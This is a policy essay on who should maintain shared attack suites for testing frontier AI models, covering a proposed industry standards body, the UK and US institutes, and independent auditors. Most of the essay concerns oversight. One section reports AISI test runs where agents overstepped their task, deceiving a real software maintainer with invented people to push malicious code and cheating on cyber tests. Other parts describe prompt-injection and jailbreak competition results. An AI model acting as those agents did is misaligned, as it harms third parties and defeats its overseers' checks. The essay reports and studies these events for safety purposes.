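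Support came quickly from some unlikely people. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the backers, and both OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the leading developers still disagreed about the government's role. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. But they agreed that someone outside the company should test a frontier model before its public release.

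### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal part of the plan soon stalled. In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would have supervised the body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead by themselves.

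Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch the new body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules. Cailian Press adds that the companies had met regularly as a working group since July and had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming its chief executive.

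These details come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and may change. The basic plan is more certain, because OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The companies' version has the industry funding that Hassabis proposed in July, but not the federal supervisor. Hassabis could answer critics by saying that the voluntary phase would lead to binding rules, but a private body cannot make its own tests a legal condition of sale. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had already told Kahn's readers that even the July plan needed independent audits and a clear timetable for becoming mandatory.

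There is a case for keeping the government out. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A politically controlled maintainer could favour one company or drop a class of tests after an election. But this argument supports a body that is independent of everyone, including the developers, and a body is not yet independent if three competitors found it and choose its first chief executive.

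The Standards Authority would say how companies should test models and who may audit them, but the reports do not mention who would keep the attacks and the grader up to date. CFR proposes nearly the reverse, with company money paying for the shared tools but not the standards. CFR's division makes better use of the developers, who have the most to contribute as engineers and suppliers of attacks.

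### Whether rivals can write fair tests

As long as each developer keeps its own suite, outsiders cannot compare the results. The White House accord of September 2026 does little to change this. According to Stan, each of the six companies is supposed to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The other commitments are external auditors, an internal safety team, a published timetable for the controls and a meeting of a board committee. None of these requires a common test, so an auditor could end up checking six companies against six different standards.

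A joint suite would solve that problem, but the developers who write it could favour their own models. A company whose models resist jailbreaks well but are vulnerable to prompt injection would have a reason to give jailbreaks more weight. The 2025 exercise suggests that the bias can be accidental and run in either direction. OpenAI's saved conversations were probably unfair to its own models, while its grader was unfair to Anthropic's. OpenAI disclosed both problems, which is reassuring, but it did so in a friendly pilot with no sales or licences at stake. In a permanent suite, each developer would need the right to examine the grader's verdicts on that developer's models, and people who work for none of the developers would have to settle disputes.

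Smaller companies worry instead that safety rules will favor their largest competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors writing them. Axios raises a similar concern about regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the companies they are supposed to control. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through complicated certification, while a start-up would have to hire them.

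Hassabis answers that models below the frontier would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about cost, but less so to concerns about control, because the body itself would decide where the frontier begins and a growing company would meet the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Publishing the harness and letting any developer run the non-secret tests for free would help more, since a small company could then find most of its problems before the official review.

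The plan also lacks some of the largest developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later, Meta signed the White House accord, which includes independent audits, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". So Meta does not seem to refuse all outside testing. But it has little reason to accept scores from a suite that three of its competitors control, and the suite is hardly shared if several major developers reject it.

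### Antitrust

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even for a good purpose. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

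The case concerns a slowdown, so it does not show that shared testing is illegal. Companies that pool attacks or use the same grader can still compete on price and quality, and can release whatever they like. The risk grows if the same body decides which models may be sold or when. Hassabis's essay allows for this, saying that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. If a federal regulator were in charge, the companies could at least say they were following public rules, a protection the planned Standards Authority would not have.

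A formal exemption seems unlikely to have much expert support. Most of the antitrust specialists the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, although they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle practical questions, such as whether companies may exchange details of an unreleased model's weaknesses, without excusing agreements on price or release dates. The developers could reduce the risk further by limiting their joint body to maintaining the software, collecting attacks and reporting scores to each company separately. Every decision about a release would be left to the individual company or the government.

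## The case for government institutes

A government institute does not compete with the companies whose models it tests, so it can pool the companies' attacks and compare their models' scores without the antitrust risk of a joint industry body. It also gains nothing when one company's model looks safer than another's. Public money can pay for ongoing maintenance, which academic grants rarely cover. An elected government can also direct the institute to serve everyone a flawed model might hurt, including people who never use AI.

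Governments also know more than anyone else about some attackers. Intelligence agencies and the police see what hostile states and criminals are trying to do, and they cannot share most of that knowledge with a university or a body run by developers. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build such information into their tests. This is a strong argument for having governments maintain an attack suite, because a maintainer who knows what real attackers want can choose test goals based on evidence instead of guessing.

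### What AISI can do

AISI is the best example of such an institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leading developers give AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, and some let it switch off safety filters that ordinary customers cannot.

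*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's defence laboratory and the Home Office among the institute's partners. For one test, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement. Some were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded or repeated them to make a large set, ran it on several models, and used an AI grader to sort the replies into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial answers. Grading insubstantial answers separately keeps empty replies from counting as successes. AISI acknowledges as a limitation that each request was a single written message with no follow-up.

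AISI also has teams of cyber and AI specialists test a model for longer, because automated tests often miss its full capabilities. In February 2026, its red team published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work on many different forbidden requests. A public institute can therefore hire people to develop new attacks.

### How Inspect works

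The AI Security Institute (AISI) has already built part of what a shared suite needs. In May 2024 it released *Inspect*, a free harness that it develops with Meridian Labs, where Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder. Inspect divides every test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the inputs and, for each one, the right answer or grading guidance. The solver gets a response from the model by sending it one message or running an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer grades the response.

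To test an email agent against prompt injection, for instance, a tester could supply inboxes with hidden instructions as the dataset, the agent as the solver, and a rule that checks outgoing mail as the scorer. The agent can run in a sandbox while Inspect logs its actions. Repeating the test on another company's model mostly means changing one setting.

Two testers who both use Inspect can still get scores that aren't comparable, because each chooses how many attempts the model gets and when to stop a long run. One of Inspect's built-in graders also has the model under test grade its own answers unless the tester specifies a different model. This may do little harm in a quiz, but in an attack suite it would mean that each model had a different grader, with the same weaknesses the attack had just exploited. A maintainer would have to standardize these settings.

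More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its own testing platform on it, and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave up its in-house software after trying Inspect for three months. Other governments use it too. So several of the bodies that might one day share an attack suite already use the same testing software.

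The ready-made tests are a separate project called Inspect Evals, which AISI created with two nonprofit partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It had more than 70 tests eight months after its launch, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and has more than 200 now. AISI no longer runs it. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer, and accepts new code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault, with logs that show it, or list a test they host themselves. This saves the maintainers from checking a lot of unfamiliar code, but whoever wrote a listed test has to maintain it.

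### What AISI keeps private

AISI is much more open with its tools than with its tests. It says it does not publish all its methods and aims because its work is too sensitive, and its research agenda omits details of its work on science that could help make weapons as well as medicines. It had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by the time it published the agenda. It also holds the full set of attacks from Gray Swan's competition, most of which are not public.

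This secrecy has the usual benefits of held-out tests, but mistakes like those Chouldechova and colleagues found in a public list could go uncorrected for years in a secret one. AISI has published a statistical method for checking AI graders, which suggests it takes the problem seriously, but outsiders still have to trust that it applies the method to its private tests.

### The international network

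AISI also coordinates a network of government bodies that could, in principle, maintain a suite together. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later, and the UK became its coordinator.

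In July 2025 the network published a joint test of AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and AISI led the part on cybersecurity. The members also checked how well models could grade an agent's behaviour. They mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when several countries run the same test, and paid less attention to the models' scores. The exercise did not create a shared test suite, but it was useful practice for sharing one, especially in languages that American developers may neglect.

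The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. Governments can agree on methods fairly easily because none of them has to share a working attack. Ten governments would find it much harder to pool secret tests, particularly any that draw on intelligence. Their interests also differ. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said of the network's discussions that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

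AISI and the American centre jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### The American centre's year

The American centre has had a much worse year than AISI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when it tested o1, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

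ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials were recently asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office.

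Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a similar plan, which The Information had reported. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The accounts rely on unnamed sources but agree on the direction.

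There is a reasonable case for moving CAISSI closer to the president. It has a role in the administration's testing of frontier models before release, and its findings have little effect if decision-makers never read them. A small unit without a permanent head also needs a powerful sponsor, and some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has separately asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

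But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and it would control tests that might embarrass them. Critics fear that it could alter or mute the findings. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because CAISI no longer publishes results that they could compare with anyone else's. More influence would be worth having if it came with a guarantee of publication. Without that guarantee, CAISI could still usefully advise the president, but it would be poorly suited to maintaining a suite that other testers have to trust.

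### The June 2026 executive order

The administration had dropped earlier security reviews of AI models as too burdensome, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but changed its mind after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too good at finding serious software flaws to release publicly. CAISI then reached voluntary testing agreements with developers.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate and more secret process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark of advanced cyber skills. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks developers who have joined the voluntary scheme to share such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners",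 which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days are a maximum, as in Hassabis's plan.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on developers' money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none exist.

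Both changes would help, and the first would suit any maintainer of secret tests. The order still covers only part of what an attack suite does, because its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not how easily a person can persuade it to hack. The NSA would also be an awkward choice to keep a collection of working attacks. It gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may sometimes benefit when a flaw stays unfixed.

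### Who gets to test first

Another government can easily interrupt AISI's work, as happened in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

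On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither company had confirmed this when the story appeared. AISI has since tested new OpenAI models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. This result does not show whether AISI had access to either model before its release.

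The interruption was short, but it showed a weakness that AISI cannot fix alone. Its access to models before release depends on the goodwill of American companies and the consent of the American government. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer could, but it can no longer warn the developer before the public is exposed. A suite that AISI alone maintained would have gone unused on those models before release, when it could have done the most good. If testers in both countries had held a copy, the Americans could at least have run the same tests while AISI waited.

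### When AISI's test reached real people

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a different kind of trouble that AISI caused that summer during a test comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do.

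In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

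Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also reports that most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Besides being dangerous, a test that lets one run affect later ones gives a poor estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

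AISI was responsible for several of the causes. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent treated breaking the rules as the only way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. It also had a warning, since on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it announced that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests.

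General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the event would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: limit internet access and require a reason for granting it, monitor tests as they ran so that staff or software could intervene, and rethink the design of its tests and their environments. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. It also planned an outside review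 by METR.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It notified GitHub, where much of this happened, and others who were affected, and it published an account in which it criticized its own decisions. A company preparing to sell the model would have had more reason to keep quiet, although OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents of their own.

### What safe testing requires of a maintainer

AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations. A maintainer strongly influences such practices because testers tend to run a harness with its default settings. If a shared suite connects agents to the internet by default, every tester who keeps that setting will repeat the mistake. The maintainer should therefore be responsible for running tests safely, as well as for checking attacks and guarding them.

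The precautions should depend on the test. A jailbreak test that only records written replies can do little damage by itself. An agent with tools needs a sandbox with network access closed unless the task requires it, and a human or automated monitor that can stop the run. Before release, the maintainer should confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route, since an impossible task makes the score unreliable and the agent more likely to try worse methods. Simulated websites, as in AgentDojo, can usually replace real ones, though they are less realistic.

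A maintainer also needs a plan for its own mistakes. AISI's riskiest cyber tests stopped for about two months. If every auditor had relied on AISI to run them, nobody would have had results for models released in that time. The maintainer should be able to withdraw a dangerous test quickly, tell every user why, and keep the rest of the suite running.

### Whether a law, a fixed budget or a duty to publish would help

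The AI Security Institute (AISI) is less secure than its size suggests. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could shrink or redirect it much like any other part of the department. A law could define its job as a maintainer, give its director a fixed term and set out who may overrule its findings. There may be an opening for such a law, because the British government announced plans in October to change legislation on AI security (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The law would not have to make AISI a regulator. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

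A law could also require developers to provide their models, but that would work better in the United States than in Britain. If Britain had had such a law in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to defy either Parliament or the White House. One American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Somebody would still have to maintain the tests of those safeguards, and a bill could easily fail to assign that job, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

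A fixed budget for several years would let an institute keep its staff and plan regular rounds of new attacks. The size of the budget matters as much as the guarantee. At the prices Canal quoted for unpublished software flaws, CAISSI's $10 million would buy between 100 and 200 of them and leave nothing for salaries. Computing is also costly. AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). But funding alone would not have kept CAISSI's reports public or its directors in their jobs.

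A duty to publish would deal with CAISSI's silence more directly and cost little. The institute would have to release each model's scores by a set deadline, with the details readers need to interpret them. It could hold back working attacks and flaws the developer had not yet fixed, provided an outsider with security clearance reviewed the decision. AISI already publishes a great deal, including a report on trends in frontier AI, but it does so by choice.

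A duty to publish could cause an institute to lose access to unreleased models, because developers who share them voluntarily may stop if they know every bad score will become public. Encouragingly, developers have kept working with AISI after some embarrassing findings, but they were able to discuss those findings with AISI before anyone else saw them. The duty would therefore work best alongside a legal right to test the models. Where a government cannot secure that right, it could let the developer see the results first and fix any flaws, then publish the scores by a set date whether or not the flaws are fixed.

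## The case for independent auditors

An independent auditor does not take orders from the minister who can redirect a government institute or the chief executive who can redirect a company's red team. If an auditor does poor work, its clients or a licensing authority can replace it, while a national institute would be much harder to replace. An auditor that tests several developers' models can also apply what it learns from one to all the others.

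Learning across companies matters a great deal for attacks, because models from different companies share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI, in which one attack template made agents break their rules on 58% of the tested behaviours with a Google model and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta. An auditor who found such a template while testing for Google could try it on other companies' models the same week, while Google's own red team would have less reason to do so.

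*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, makes the same argument about defences, which auditors can pass from experienced developers to less experienced ones. It also gives two reasons for preferring private auditors to government ones. Governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to adapt to new models, and a government that already regulates AI would gain even more power if it also audited it. The paper would still have governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. The troubles at the US Commerce Department's testing centre since the paper came out have made both reasons more persuasive.

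### What the auditors do and what they hold

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and how companies develop and use them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

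Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI. They will check whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the old practice of testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

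The nonprofit Transluce has a job closer to a maintainer's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Academics give open test suites this kind of scrutiny, and the pilot extends it to tests that only one company can see.

Very little of this announced work involves people attacking a model's safeguards. METR and Apollo mostly build tests of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do on its own, which would fill only part of an attack suite. Testers who want the largest collections of attacks therefore have to go to commercial firms such as Gray Swan, rather than to the auditors with the deepest access.

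### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents that ran on 22 frontier models. The sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prizes totalled $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 simulated scenarios, each with tools, rules for the agent and criteria for what counted as breaking them. For example, an attacker might try to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. An AI grader gave the first verdict, and AISI experts ruled on appeals.

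The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed, though Anthropic's models were the most resistant. Instructions hidden in data the agent would read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent.

The success rate also depends heavily on what is counted. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7% overall because it divides by user sessions, and an attacker could make many attempts in one session. If one auditor counted attempts and another counted sessions, a buyer could easily think the first auditor's client had the much safer model.

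The team then used a stricter AI grader to choose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks broke the models' rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts the rate was close to 100% for most models. High rates were to be expected, because the team had chosen attacks that had already worked, mostly on the same models. The attacks' success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini is more striking, because neither model had been in the competition.

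The team planned to publish the test cases but keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard and refresh it with attacks from later competitions. Gray Swan handled its next large competition in a similar way. So a private company already collects, updates and guards attacks on frontier models. The British and American governments have copies of at least one large set.

### What a full audit would involve

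*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as an outsider's rigorous check of a developer's systems, practices, and safety and security claims, using non-public information. The lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, and the co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Many of them work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, so the paper's case for private auditors warrants some caution.

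The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A developer's best-known product may resist attack while a version made for one large customer has weaker filters. A small change, such as giving the model a new tool, can also invalidate an earlier result. A maintainer can supply a reliable attack success rate for one configuration, but an auditor has to work out what it means for everything else the company runs.

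The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can trust an audit.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the audit can offer | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information about it | Can catch some honest mistakes, but relies heavily on what the company says | Yes, with early examples |
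| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records and staff | Repeats some of the company's own tests and looks at its wider practices | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with the right to examine any area of concern | Can find subtler errors and begins to address deliberate deception | Not yet |
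| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the company's systems, hardware and management | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

Auditors would use attack suites even at the lowest level, AAL-1, where they run private tests and do some red teaming. An AAL-2 auditor attacks the model much more extensively and checks that it is the one customers get. The paper also argues that a fixed checklist is not enough, a lesson it takes from penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their computer systems. So auditors would need their own attackers even if someone else gave them an excellent suite.

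The paper's call for continuous checks would change a maintainer's work the most. An audit can go out of date within days, so the paper proposes that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Auditors would do occasional deep reviews, with extra ones after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the model's public behaviour continuously.

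Auditors could do that monitoring by running part of an attack suite every day, but this would use up secret tests quickly because the developer may be able to record any attack sent through its API and train against it. A maintainer could rotate a small set of attacks for daily checks and save the rest for the deep reviews, but this would still require far more new attacks than an annual audit does.

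### The September 2026 conditions

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both offered outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out five minimum conditions for accepting such access. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The evaluators must be independent, so a frontier company may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Any redactions should be temporary and protect only a few interests, such as security and customers' privacy. The company must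 not retaliate over an unwelcome finding by suing or cutting off funding. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable work.

The letter points to a standard called AEF-1 as a start on turning such conditions into fixed terms, and lists the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more specific method, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to prove or disprove each one. This method would suit an attack suite well, because an auditor can tell which tests to run from a claim such as "this model resists prompt injection in email", and a clear failure would disprove it.

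OpenAI has since started its pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

These five conditions are sensible, but they would not make two audits comparable, because evaluators who meet them all could still use different attacks, graders and counting rules. Being open about methods would help readers notice the differences but would not remove them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point, that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

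### Which laws create work for auditors

Illinois has gone further than any other state by passing SB 315, which requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make developers publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

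However, the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). If the developer commits to little red teaming in its framework, an auditor could approve the company even though its models are easy to attack. So the law will create work for auditors but may not create much demand for a good attack suite.

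The FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July 2026 in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), would go beyond this for the biggest companies, and OpenAI supports it. Under the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, or verifier, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

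The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. This is close to the continuous checking that Brundage and his co-authors want. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The verifier would therefore have a legally enforceable duty to update its tests, which no volunteer maintainer of an open suite has.

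The bill's text would also make each verifier responsible for maintaining its own tests, a point that Trahan's summary left open. Each applicant for a licence would propose benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them current. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security would decide whether the plan was adequate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the code covers misuse and unintended behaviour fully, while the California and New York laws cover them only in part. Developers who sign the July 2025 version agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the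 second exception, a shortage of auditors could become a reason to do no outside testing.

### How many auditors there are

There is probably a shortage of independent auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, and the teams whose size is public have six people each. Under the White House accord, six companies are meant to have hired auditors by the end of December. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also seem to expect a slow start, since the bill would give the largest developers a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity is licensed. It would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

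The auditing field may also be less varied than it looks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations share funders and people. For example, one METR board member is a former founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who calls claims that AI will destroy humanity "crank", and a shared adviser does not show that two groups write the same tests. But if their staff learned the work from the same small group of people, a second auditor may miss some of the attacks the first one missed.

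There are few auditors, which weakens the argument that a failing one is easy to replace. Replacing an auditor that also maintains the tests is even harder, because its successor would start without its attacks, grading data and past scores. The FRONTIER Act would make a verifier keep its reports and supporting materials for five years, but keeping records does not give a successor a working test suite. Before the auditor began work, a developer, regulator or group of clients would need to agree on who would own the tests.

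### Why competing auditors would keep their tests private

Under a system like the FRONTIER Act's, an auditor's suite of attacks would be one of its main assets. The auditor would have spent money finding the attacks, and it would need a good collection to get a licence. Giving them to a rival would help the rival win clients. Every auditor would like to see the others' attacks, since it could lose its licence over a flaw it missed, but each would have a reason to wait for another to share first.

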